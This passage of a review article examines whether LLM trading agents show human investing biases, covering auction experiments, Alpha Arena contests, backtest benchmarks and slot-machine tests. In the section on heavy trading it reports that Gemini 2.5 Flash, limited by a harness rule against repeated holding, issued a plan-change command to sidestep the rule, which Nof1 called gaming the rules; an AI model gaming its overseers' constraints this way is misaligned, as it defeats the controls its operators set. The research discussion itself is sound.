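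The prompts are another reason to doubt that purchase prices caused the selling. Each round's update listed the agent's cash, its shares, the last three market prices and its recent trades, but not its average purchase price. An agent could have chosen to record its costs in the notes it carried from round to round. The instructions did give the value of 14, and after the practice rounds each agent had to review whether it had bought above that value or sold below it. An agent that learned from this review would sell when the price rose above 14.

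Ouyang and Sui also had another model, DeepSeek, read the agents' notes and score them from 0 to 1 for signs of the disposition effect. The agents' reflections scored 0.06 higher when the price was above 14. But under the scoring guide, a note that talks about locking in profits gets 0.5 even if it shows no sign of holding on to losers. Agents have more profits to talk about when the price is high, so these scores don't resolve the objection.

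The pooled coefficients also don't show which models had the effect, although Ouyang and Sui say it persisted across all of them. When DeepSeek V3 agents traded only with each other, the price stayed at 14 almost throughout, so they had hardly any gains to react to. Prices strayed furthest in the GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B markets.

A better analysis of the same data would compare agents within one round of one market. They all face the same price and the same true value, but some paid more for their shares than others. The comparison would still be flawed, because the agents that paid the most may be the most optimistic and might keep their shares for that reason. A new experiment could avoid this by assigning purchase prices at random. With the market price at 16, researchers could tell half the agents that their shares had cost 12 and the other half 18. If the first half sold more,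 the purchase price would be the cause.

### When the model must buy or sell

In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences. They simulated a stock market with 1,000 traders. Nearly all followed conventional formulas, but up to five used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to decide whether to buy or sell, while fixed rules set the price and size of each order. In one run with five of these agents, they bought and sold about equally often overall, but when the price was at a record high they placed 291 sell orders and 102 buy orders.

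The clearer evidence comes from a separate test in which each model made a single decision. The model had bought ten shares at 300 each and still had 30,000 in cash. The researchers drew a new price at random, between 300 and about 495 for a gain or between about 182 and 300 for a loss. The prompt gave the profit or loss on the shares, along with the highest and lowest prices so far. The researchers ran each situation 100 times, and the table shows how many trials ended in a sell order.

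| Model | Gain, price below its record high | Loss, price at a record low | Loss, price above its record low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 26 | 35 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 87 | 7 | 20 |

When a gain coincided with a record high, GPT-4o sold in 97 trials instead of 85. Qwen's count barely changed, at 86. Hashimoto and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o also treated the earlier peak as a reference point, so a share bought at 300 and now worth 350 could seem like a loss if it had once reached 400.

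These percentages exaggerate any disposition effect because the models had to answer "buy" or "sell" and could not choose to hold. The prompt also discouraged orders for zero shares. A person with a slight preference for taking profits would still hold most winners on most days, as Odean's investors did, but a model with the same preference might sell in nearly every trial when forced to choose. A "buy" after a loss is also hard to interpret, because it could come from a model that would have held if given the option.

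Other instructions in the prompt could have affected the answers. The model was told to behave as an investor and to explain its reason and emotion in as much detail as possible, which could have led it to write like an anxious or excited person. It was also told to keep a balanced portfolio and to sell if it felt that it held a lot of stock, but this is unlikely to explain the selling after gains, since ten shares at 495 made up only about 14 per cent of the portfolio.

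The test has a problem similar to the auction's. Every model had paid 300, so a gain always meant that the price had risen and a loss always meant that it had fallen. A model that expected prices to return to their earlier level would sell after a rise and buy after a fall, whatever it had paid. Here too, varying only the purchase price would show whether a model was responding to its own gain or loss, or only to the change in price.

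### The near-zero result

The evidence against a disposition effect comes from *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026). Yee and Koh gave invented investment problems to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models answered as investors with one of six profiles, such as "rational", "loss-averse" or "overconfident". Each model simulated 100 investors per profile in each of eight experiments, giving 19,200 answers in all. The paper's total of 24,000 includes a fifth model, which Yee and Koh dropped because its answers were often incomplete or in the wrong format.

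The disposition effect, measured as a ratio, was 0.06 with the rational profile and 0.21 with the profile that raised it most, which is still 87 per cent below the 1.60 measured for people. With the rational profile, the model was told to be an analytical investor who relies on expected values and updates its beliefs correctly, so the 0.06 does not show how a model behaves without a profile.

The ratio is a more serious problem. For people, Yee and Koh define it as PGR divided by PLR, and their appendix gives 1.0 as the value for no bias. On that scale, 0.06 would mean that a model was about 17 times as likely to sell a given loser as a given winner, which is a very strong effect in the opposite direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratio of 0.00 would mean that it never sold a winner.

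Yee and Koh nevertheless describe the result as a near-zero disposition effect, so they may have used a different scale for the models than for humans. If 0.06 were the difference between PGR and PLR, for example, it would be slightly larger than the 0.05 in Odean's accounts. Until the scale is clear, the study can't support a claim that models are free of the effect.

Yee and Koh don't consider this measure reliable either. When they split the data in half, the halves gave inconsistent results, and the estimates varied widely between models. Yee and Koh suggest that models lack the emotional attachment that people have to their investments. That may be true, but a ratio with an unclear scale is weak evidence for it.

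Four language models answered ten trick questions about the disposition effect, designed to test whether they were reasoning or repeating a stereotype. In one, a model must sell either a share that has fallen from $100 to $85 or one that has risen from $100 to $115. Both have the same prospects, but selling the loser saves 45 cents a share in tax, so that is the right choice. The models' pass rates ranged from 65 to 88 per cent.

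In two of the three questions that Yee and Koh print, the right answer is to sell the winner. One involves a portfolio that has drifted from 60 per cent shares to 72 per cent and needs rebalancing. An investor with a disposition effect would also sell the winner, so only the reason given could show whether the choice came from sound reasoning or from the bias.

### One model, different answers

All three experiments included GPT-4o. It sold in at least 85 of 100 trials when Hashimoto and colleagues presented it with a gain, but Yee and Koh measured a ratio of only 0.06. Even if the two teams used different versions of GPT-4o, a difference that large probably comes mostly from test design.

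The difference between questionnaires and markets can't by itself explain the results. The strongest selling of winners came from single questions, and the auction, which most resembled real trading, produced only a small effect.

How the prompt presents the purchase price may matter more. Hashimoto and colleagues stated the profit or loss in the prompt, and the model responded strongly. In the auction, an agent had to work out its average cost from past trades, and the effect was a few percentage points. This fits the idea that showing a model its profit or loss encourages it to react, but the comparison is rough because only Hashimoto and colleagues' test ruled out holding.

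The role given to the model probably matters too. One team asked for emotion and another for rational calculation, and each got something close to what it asked for. The auction prompt also told agents to be rational and maximise profit, which may have kept the effect small.

Research on loss aversion, a related tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, suggests that prompts can easily shape such answers. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found that models accepted 51 per cent more gambles after reading one paper about people's loss aversion than after reading another. A human study with fewer than 50 participants influenced the models about as much as one with more than 10,000. A prompt that describes how investors typically behave may therefore produce that behaviour, even if little evidence supports the description.

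Models can also behave differently in the same experiment. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) compared 16 strongly loss-averse agents with 16 weakly loss-averse ones to see whether they kept their trading style after losing money. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen behaved largely as the theory of loss aversion predicts, while DeepSeek did so less consistently. The experiment did not test which shares the agents sold.

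It is unclear whether newer models are less biased. The three experiments on selling winners don't show this either way, because none tested a current model. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) compares models' answers with rational and typical human ones. Ouyang and Sui cite an earlier version for the finding that larger models have fewer biases.

### What a proper test would need

A laboratory test could avoid confusing a gain with an overpriced share by using a task in which past gains are a reason to hold, as Weber and Camerer's 1998 experiment did. Aamodt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?*, registered a trial based on that experiment, with PGR minus PLR as the main outcome. Participants trade six assets over 14 rounds. In each round, every asset either rises by 6 per cent or falls by 5 per cent. Each asset's chance of rising is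 fixed between 40 and 60 per cent, but participants don't know which assets have the better odds.

An asset with a 60 per cent chance of rising gains 1.6 per cent a round on average, and one with a 40 per cent chance loses 0.6 per cent. A run of gains suggests that an asset has the higher chance of rising, so a sensible investor would tend to keep winners and sell losers. An agent that did the opposite would clearly be making a mistake. The trial planned to recruit 294 human investors, some of whom could consult ChatGPT, and its registry entry lists no results. Researchers could give the same task to agents trading on their own.

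How agents behave in customers' accounts is a separate question, and answering it requires PGR and PLR from real trading records. The largest published record is in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). It covers 3,505 customer-funded accounts, all running on Qwen3-235B, that traded cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026, and a later group of several hundred agents that made mostly simulated trades. The study reports win rates, holding times and exits, but not PGR or PLR.

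The agents' win rate is weak evidence against a strong disposition effect. An investor who sells winners quickly and keeps losers will normally profit on a large share of completed trades, because the losing positions remain unsold. The later group of agents made money on only 41 per cent of their completed trades over four days in August, compared with 50 per cent for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. But poor choices of what to buy would also lower the win rate, and so would borrowing, because the exchange automatically closes a position held with borrowed money when its losses grow too large.

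Completed trades alone can't show whether an agent sells winners and holds losers, because PGR and PLR also depend on the winners and losers it kept. Barton and colleagues warn that counting only closed positions can leave out half of the positions' histories. For the later group, they stored every trade and valued the accounts about every two and a half minutes, so they could probably calculate both proportions.

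The trading company Hygentra AI has published data on its own agents, but only for completed trades. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,627 positions that four agents closed between February and August, 18 per cent of them with real orders. Nearly every position had a preset price at which the software would take a profit or cut a loss. A PGR calculated for these agents would therefore mostly reflect Hygentra's settings rather than the model's own preferences.

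A real-account test would also need roughly 670 gains and 670 losses, counted on days when the agent sold something, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as Odean's. An agent with five shares that sold once a week would take about five years to produce that many. This estimate is optimistic because shares tend to rise and fall together. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position in their data as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. A correction of that size would raise the requirement to about 4,200 of each.

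A broker such as Robinhood could collect that many, though no single customer could. The broker would need to exclude trades that customers had specified, such as scheduled rebalancing, and record whether each agent's harness displayed the purchase price.

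## Do trading agents trade too much, and do they earn back the cost?

Suppose an agent with $10,000 buys $1,000 of shares and sells $1,000 of shares on each of the year's 252 trading days. Its annual turnover is $252,000 divided by $10,000, or about 25, roughly ten times that of the most active fifth of Barber and Odean's households. If each purchase and each sale costs 10 basis points, the agent pays $2 a day, or $504 a year. To match buy-and-hold after costs, it must earn about 5 percentage points more before costs.

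The yearly cost, as a share of the account, is twice the turnover multiplied by the cost per side. At 5 basis points a side, the same agent would pay $252. Borrowing to trade, or *leverage*, raises the cost as a share of the investor's own money, because the investor pays to trade the whole position, including the borrowed part. An agent that puts up $1,000 and borrows the rest of a $10,000 position pays $20 to open and close it at 10 basis points a side, which is 2 per cent of its own money.

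In tests, language models have made anything from one trade in a year to about a hundred a day. Most of them earned less than they would have by leaving a portfolio alone, but trading costs were often not the main reason.

### Alpha Arena

The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a public contest in which models trade real money without human intervention. In the first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models started with $10,000 each. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow a coin's price, never expire, and let a trader bet on a rise or a fall with borrowed money. Every two to three minutes, each model received the latest prices, some technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. It could then open a position, close one or hold.

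The final balances below are calculated from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, which also gives the fees and the trade counts for Gemini and Claude. Qwen's trade count comes from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

| Model | Final balance | Trades | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | 43 | $1,654 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | – | – |
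| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | 38 | – |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | 238 | $1,331 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | – | – |

Together the six models lost 28 per cent of their money. Sources disagree on the exact balances of the losing models. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* repeats figures from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, that leave Claude with $5,799 and GPT-5 with $4,126. Both sets of figures have the same two winners and place GPT-5 last.

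Gemini made more than five times as many trades as Qwen but paid less in fees, because fees depend on the value traded and Qwen took much larger positions. Without fees, Qwen would have made about $3,890 instead of $2,230, so fees took more than two-fifths of its profit before fees. Gemini would still have lost about $4,340 without fees, which made up less than a quarter of its loss. Poor execution prices may have added to its costs, but most of the loss probably came from prices moving against its positions.

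Fees did more harm in Nof1's trial runs before the season, when trading costs dominated the results. The agents kept taking small, quick gains that the fees wiped out. Nof1 then changed the prompt to ask for fewer and larger positions, each with a planned exit, and introduced leverage. Gemini therefore made its 238 trades under a prompt that discouraged frequent trading. The trial runs are better evidence of how these models trade with less guidance, but Nof1's post includes no trade counts or balances for them.

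Frequent prompting did not by itself make the models trade. In one example from Nof1's post, Claude bought about $67,000 of bitcoin with an account worth $10,259. It then held at 443 consecutive checks over almost 16 hours, until the price reached its preset target and the software closed the position. Each model had roughly 10,000 checks over the whole season, and even Gemini opened a position at only about one in 40.

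Nof1's next season, numbered 1.5, ran from 20 November to early December 2025. According to Sina, the eight models traded synthetic tokens that track the Nasdaq index and six companies, including Tesla and Nvidia, and that have different liquidity and settlement rules from ordinary shares. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes them as US technology stocks. Each model had $10,000 in each of four contests: a baseline, one with strict stop-losses, one that showed the models their rivals' balances and rankings, and one that lifted the limits on borrowing.

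Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the group as a whole lost about a third of its capital. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 35 per cent with 158 trades in the contest that showed the rivals' results. Under the same prompt, Qwen made 1,418 trades, about 100 a day. A Qwen model had made only 43 trades in the first season, so trading frequency doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a model. The assets, the prompts and the market had all changed since then, and any of these could explain the difference.

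Azhang told Bloomberg, in an article republished by ThinkAdvisor, that language models mistime trades, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often, and that they need a sophisticated harness to have any chance of making money. Nof1's business is a system that lets retail traders build such agents, so Azhang has a commercial interest in that conclusion. According to Sina, the second full season had not started by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to run longer contests and to add buy-and-hold and simple momentum strategies for comparison.

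Results elsewhere are similarly poor. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 trading contests for AI models. ThinkAdvisor reports that every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. When a contest has many entrants, at least one will usually make a profit by luck alone, so the median is more informative.

### Currency trading in Hong Kong

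In *Testing AI in the Real World*, the University of Hong Kong's business school tested newer models in a calmer market. Ten agents traded currencies, a stock index and precious metals for six weeks from April 2026. Each had $100,000 and the same tools, live data and leverage settings. The researchers did not prescribe a strategy. The school calls this live trading but does not say in its announcement whether real money was at stake.

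DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each made more than 1,000 trades. DeepSeek lost 15.1 per cent, the most of any model, and Claude also lost heavily. The three most profitable models, Qwen3.5 Plus, Kimi K2.5 and Seed-2.0-Lite, made between 500 and 800 trades each. Qwen gained 9.9 per cent, although in one passage of the announcement the strongest return is Kimi's. GPT-5.4 and GLM finished near break-even, while MiniMax had one of the larger losses. Grok-4.1 Fast made the fewest trades, about 200, and was not among the three most profitable.

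Although the agents that traded most did badly, those that traded least did not do best. DeepSeek and Gemini also borrowed relatively heavily, which further complicates the comparison. The announcement gives no figures for trading costs. If DeepSeek had made 1,000 trades of $20,000 each and paid one basis point to open and another to close each trade, it would have spent $4,000, or 4 per cent of its account. That would be a serious cost, but it would leave most of the 15 per cent loss unexplained.

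### Benchmarks against buy-and-hold

Benchmarks usually replay past markets and compare each agent with a passive portfolio. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had thirteen models trade shares in 20 large American companies over 82 trading days from March to June 2025. Each model started with $100,000 in cash and decided once a day whether to increase, reduce or hold each position. Each model's return is the average of three runs.

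Eight of the thirteen models beat buy-and-hold, although the abstract says most struggled to do so. Buy-and-hold, with an equal investment in all 20 shares, gained 0.4 per cent. The best model, a Qwen3 reasoning model, gained 2.5 per cent. GPT-5 gained 0.3 per cent, and the worst model, a small open model from OpenAI, lost 2.8 per cent.

These leads are small enough for trading costs to matter. StockBench converts each decision into shares at the opening price, and its description of that step includes no commission or spread. If each purchase and each sale cost 10 basis points, an agent that bought and sold a tenth of its account every day would have lost about 1.6 percentage points of return over the 82 days. That cost would have put three of the eight successful models behind buy-and-hold and left the other five barely ahead. Agents that traded less would have kept more of their lead.

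*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) did charge for trades. Its benchmark covers 56 large American companies in three periods: the rising market of January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth trading day, the agent could buy, sell or hold. The prompt suggested no trading style. Every order filled at the next morning's price and cost 5 basis points plus a tenth of the overnight price change. Large orders incurred a further charge.

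Several of the six models were from 2026, but none were among the strongest now available. The table shows their average percentage returns in runs that hid company names and dates. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
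| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| SPY | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
| Equal holdings of all 56 shares | +11.4 | −12.4 | +40.1 |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |

Every model trailed SPY in 2026 and beat it in 2022, largely because the agents kept around half their money in cash. Cash reduces gains when shares rise and losses when they fall. The equal holdings did so well in 2020 partly because Wang chose companies that are large today, which favours shares that have since risen.

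Wang's agents did not trade very often, placing 9,101 orders across 91 runs, or about 100 per run. If each order had moved a tenth of the account, the basic charge of 5 basis points would have cost about 0.5 per cent over a run. That is far too little to explain why GPT-5.6 Luna gained only 0.9 per cent in 2020 while SPY gained 17.2 per cent.

The timing of the trades did more harm than their cost. At the market's peak in February 2020, the agents held on average 69 per cent of their money in shares. They held 14 per cent at the low in March and only 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the rebound. An agent can lose far more from a few badly timed sales than from a year of small fees, and this loss can't be measured from turnover alone.

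Wang also separated the returns from general market exposure from those due to stock-picking. An agent that holds shares in a rising market will make money whichever shares it picks, and one that favours growth companies will gain when those companies do well. The return left after allowing for such exposures is called *alpha*. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3 per cent a year (95 per cent interval −4.7 to 0.1). The agents' choices of shares therefore did not earn back their costs, and may have lost money.

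Like human investors, these agents seem to favour shares that attract attention. The five models that traded regularly bought 7.9 per cent of the available shares with good news about earnings or company forecasts, but only 1.6 per cent of those with no good news. Yet the benchmark's news score had almost no relation to the following week's returns, and two models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines from their prompts.

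### Why trading results mislead

Many of these tests were too short to distinguish skill from luck. Qwen and DeepSeek had roughly doubled their money by 27 October 2025, a week before Alpha Arena's first season ended, according to Protos. DeepSeek finished with a gain of only 5 per cent. If Nof1 had ended the season that day, the results might have been taken as evidence that language models trade very well.

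Wang's repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance. Two runs of the same model in the same market, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. For a typical run of about a year, the standard error of alpha was 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would need an alpha of roughly 14 per cent a year to be distinguishable from zero in one such run.

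The choice of assets can matter as much. When Chen and colleagues let the model Kimi K2 trade ten stocks instead of five, its average return rose from −4.6 per cent to 3.2 per cent. We can't infer much from either result about how the model would do with a customer's portfolio.

Live tests such as LiveTradeBench and Agent Market Arena send models prices and news in real time, so the outcomes cannot be in the models' training data. But each test covers only one path of the market. LiveTradeBench lasted 50 days, and Wang points out that nobody can rerun those days for a newer model.

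Replaying old markets avoids that problem, but the model may have learned what happened next from its training data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53 per cent. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* cites this kind of memory as the reason to distrust spectacular results from backtests, which are tests on historical prices. Sury describes *Profit Mirage*, a 2025 paper in which the best agents lost at least half their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended.

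Knowing the past doesn't always help an agent, however. Wang found that Luna's forecasts for 2022 and the other periods were no better when it could see the companies' real names. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended backtests of language models to two decades and more than 100 shares, and the advantages that earlier studies had reported shrank.

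A careless backtest can also let a rule trade on news before it was published. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. It earned 32 basis points a trade on 2026 data when Wang matched headlines to closing prices by date. But companies often publish their results in the evening, so the rule was often trading at a price set before the news came out. When Wang used each headline's actual publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points a trade.

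A backtest also has to assume when and at what price each order fills, and many unrealistically assume that the whole order fills at the closing price. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested five language models and seven conventional strategies on the same computer-generated prices under different assumptions. One version filled every order immediately. A more realistic version delayed orders, let large orders move the price and left some orders unfilled.

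Xue ranked the strategies by Sharpe ratio (average return divided by how much returns fluctuate), once with perfect fills and once with realistic ones. With two assets in a calm market, the two rankings put about nine in ten pairs of strategies in the same order, but in a volatile market this fell to about six in ten. Chance alone would give five in ten. Conventional strategies took all of the top five places with perfect fills, but language models took four of them with realistic fills.

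Xue does not treat this as proof that language models trade better. Each run contained only 12 decisions, and the estimates are very uncertain. The rankings were more stable with ten assets, or when Xue ranked strategies by total return. The problem is therefore worst in short, volatile contests with few assets, such as Alpha Arena, although Alpha Arena did use real fills.

Even buy-and-hold's return depends on how the test sets it up. Under Xue's harshest assumptions, it returned 2.5 percentage points more on average when it started out already holding its shares than when it had to buy them first. An agent could therefore beat one version and lose to the other with the same trades.

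*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that reported alpha should not count as evidence that a trading agent is ready for use. The finance newsletter harbourfrontquant reports in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* that the paper proposes six protocols for reporting results. By the same reasoning, a loss over 17 days of trading cryptocurrencies with borrowed money is weak evidence that an agent would lose money on a customer's ordinary shares.

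### When heavy trading is the model's own choice

High turnover is a model's mistake only if it results from the model's decisions rather than a user's instructions, such as being told to trade every morning. In the production records that Barton and colleagues studied, users supplied strategies and settings to the agents, so the trades reflect the users as well as the model.

A test's rules can also push a model to trade. In an early version of its harness, Nof1 barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from holding more than three times in a row. The model's private reasoning included complaints about the limit. It then issued a command that changed its trading plan without placing a trade, and went back to holding. Nof1 correctly reported this as gaming the rules, but the model was also avoiding a trade. A model that followed the rule as intended would have traded, and a researcher who saw only its orders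 might have concluded that it overtraded.

Hiding company names and dates in a test can also change how much a model trades. In Wang's data, GPT-5.6 Luna placed an average of 161 orders per run when they were hidden and 71 when they were visible, with the same markets, instructions and costs. Gemini 3.5 Flash also traded less when it could see the names, while Claude Haiku 4.5 traded more. Trade counts from anonymised tests may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model would trade in a real account.

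To show that an agent is biased toward overtrading, a test would need to let it choose not to trade, tell it what trades cost, and give it no reward for activity. The test would also need to show that the agent's extra trades lost money after costs. It could do this by comparing the account with an untouched copy, as Barber and Odean did for households, restarting the comparison each month and repeating the test in several markets. The account should start with a portfolio, since an agent that starts with cash has to buy something before it can hold it.

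Wang's runs come close to this standard because the agents could choose not to trade and paid for each trade. Over the next 20 trading days, the shares they bought beat SPY by 1.01 percentage points on average, and the shares they sold beat it by 0.94 points. Swapping one for the other therefore gained 0.07 points before costs, which was less than the trading cost of at least 0.10 points. Over five days, the swap lost 0.14 points even before costs.

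Such small differences could easily be due to chance, and some of the sales moved money into cash instead of another share. The result suggests mild overtrading at most, and the agents did better than the human investors, whose purchases lagged their sales by more than two per cent over the following year. But Wang's agents made decisions only once a week, and an agent that reviews its account every trading day has five times as many chances to make a swap that does not cover its cost.

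## Do they take more risk after gains or losses?

There is almost no direct evidence on whether language models show the house-money effect, the tendency to take more risk after a gain. No preprint appears to repeat Thaler and Johnson's gambles with a model, or to vary a trading agent's past profits while holding the market constant. The closest studies ask models to make hypothetical bets or let them play a simulated slot machine. Some models seem to bet more after losses, and sometimes after wins, but part of that pattern comes from how the researchers measured it.

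A precursor, *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), had a model imitate how people would act if they had just lost $5 gambling and could play double or nothing at worse than even odds. The model's answers therefore reflect what it had learned about human gamblers, not necessarily what it would do after a loss of its own.

### Wagers after paper and settled results

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, came closest to a direct test. They described gains and losses of various sizes, some still on paper and others settled, to 25 models. Each model then gave its next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and its preferred level of slot machine risk, from 1 to 5. The study produced more than 53,000 usable wagers.

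After a large paper loss, the models wagered more than after breaking even, as people often do. After paper gains they wagered less, the opposite of the house-money effect, but tended to prefer riskier machines. They also wagered more after larger settled losses, whereas the people in Imas's experiment took less risk once they had paid their losses.

Walsh and Barkett compared settled results with a small settled loss, so their main analysis can't show whether a settled loss makes a model take more risk than no loss at all. It also doesn't directly compare a paper loss with a settled loss of the same size, which was the main purpose of the human experiment. Pooling 25 models may also hide some that behave like people and others that do the opposite.

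Walsh and Barkett also examined the internal activity of one small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. They found a pattern that was stronger for settled results than for paper ones in 91 per cent of matched pairs of new prompts. But when they strengthened or weakened the pattern, the median change in the wager was zero. The model's internal activity apparently reflected whether a loss was final without that affecting its bet, although they intervened on only one layer of one model.

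### Why better models may keep the habit

*Behavioral Economics of AI* gives some reason to doubt that risk-taking after gains will fade as models improve, which we would expect if it were simply a mistake about the odds. Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin asked twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, released between 2022 and 2024, sixteen classic psychology questions. They asked each model each question 100 times and classified the answers as rational, human-like (the usual human mistake) or neither.

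Six questions were about preferences, such as how a model weighs a possible loss against a possible gain. The other ten were about beliefs, such as whether a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. For each kind of answer, the table shows the number of questions on which most of a model's answers were of that kind.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
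|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

More advanced models answered questions about beliefs more rationally, but their answers about preferences were more human-like. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two belief questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, and Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Within the same generation, larger models gave fewer rational answers about preferences than smaller ones, though the increase in human-like answers with size was not statistically significant.

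Two tasks closer to investing gave similar results. When the models forecast the next value in a series, the smaller ones overestimated how long recent movements would persist, a form of extrapolation, while the larger ones were nearly right. But the larger models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. In the other task, models saw price charts and decided how much to invest, and the larger models responded more to visually striking price moves, as people do.

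An agent can change how much risk it takes after a gain or loss without misjudging any odds. Thaler and Johnson offered a $9 bet at the same odds to people who had just won $30 and people who had just lost $30. Most of the winners accepted it, and most of the losers refused. Training that improves an agent's forecasts may not change how strongly it avoids possible losses. An agent can also take more risk because it mistakes a lucky month for proof of skill, and better models should make that mistake less often.

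Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, but they did not test this. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), which tested five models on choices framed as gains or losses, instead proposes that models acquire human attitudes to risk from language itself. Under either explanation, more capable models could still have these attitudes.

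None of the sixteen questions tests the house-money effect, though. The closest is Kahneman and Tversky's pair of choices after an imaginary gift of $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like pair of answers every time, taking the certain gain but gambling to avoid the loss. Those answers don't take the gift into account, whereas a gambler playing with house money would let it influence the bet. Llama 3 70B gave the rational answers every time. The study shows that models' preferences can become more human-like as the models improve, but not that they become more prone to the house-money effect, and the newest models it tested are two years old.

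Telling the models to be rational helped only slightly. One sentence asking a model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. Asking it to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered the share on preference questions by 3.9 points.

Longer instructions did no better. On three questions about gains, losses and probabilities, a four-step procedure for calculating the best choice did not reduce the biases. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid those mistakes, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. A customer who pastes an article about investing mistakes into an agent's instructions could therefore make its decisions less rational.

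### Loss aversion written into the prompt

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* gave agents a bias and then checked whether they acted on it. Li, Wan and colleagues simulated trading in five American stocks over 2024. Each of the 32 agents traded on either price patterns or company accounts, and every ten trading days it chose whether to keep that style or switch to the other.

Half the agents had a strongly loss-averse personality, with instructions to "Hold or even add to losers" in the hope of breaking even and to postpone major changes after losses. The other half had instructions to cut losers decisively and ignore the purchase price.

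Li, Wan and colleagues looked at the times when each agent kept its style and scored the agent on how far its return had fallen compared with the previous ten days. If the prompts had no effect, a randomly chosen loss-averse agent would outscore a randomly chosen agent from the other group half the time. It did so 84 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 79 per cent with Gemini and Qwen, and 76 per cent with DeepSeek. All four results are statistically significant. With only 32 agents per model, the gap between DeepSeek and the next two models is too small to establish that DeepSeek is less loss-averse.

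The score is also a poor measure of reluctance to switch, because it averages only over the times when an agent kept its style. If two groups made identical decisions about style, the group with the more volatile portfolios would still score higher. Agents that add to losing shares may well have more volatile portfolios, so the score could partly reflect their daily trading.

The experimenters wrote the reluctance to accept losses into the prompt, so even a perfect score would show only that the agents followed their instructions. When the experimenters removed the personalities from GPT-4o-mini and split the agents at random, the two groups scored about the same. But random groups should score the same whether or not every agent is loss-averse, so this check doesn't show whether the model is loss-averse by default. The experiment also doesn't show whether agents take larger risks to recover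 their losses, because it measured whether they kept to a trading style, not whether they raised their stakes.

### Slot machines

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models bet on a slot machine. Six models each started with $100, and the machine paid three times the stake with a probability of 30 per cent. Each dollar staked returned 90 cents on average, so the best choice was to stop at once. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model chose a stake of $5 to $100. Games ended when the model stopped or ran out of money.

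The table shows the percentage of games that ended in bankruptcy, with 1,600 games per model under each rule.

| Model | Fixed $10 bets | Model chose the stake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0 | 20.5 |
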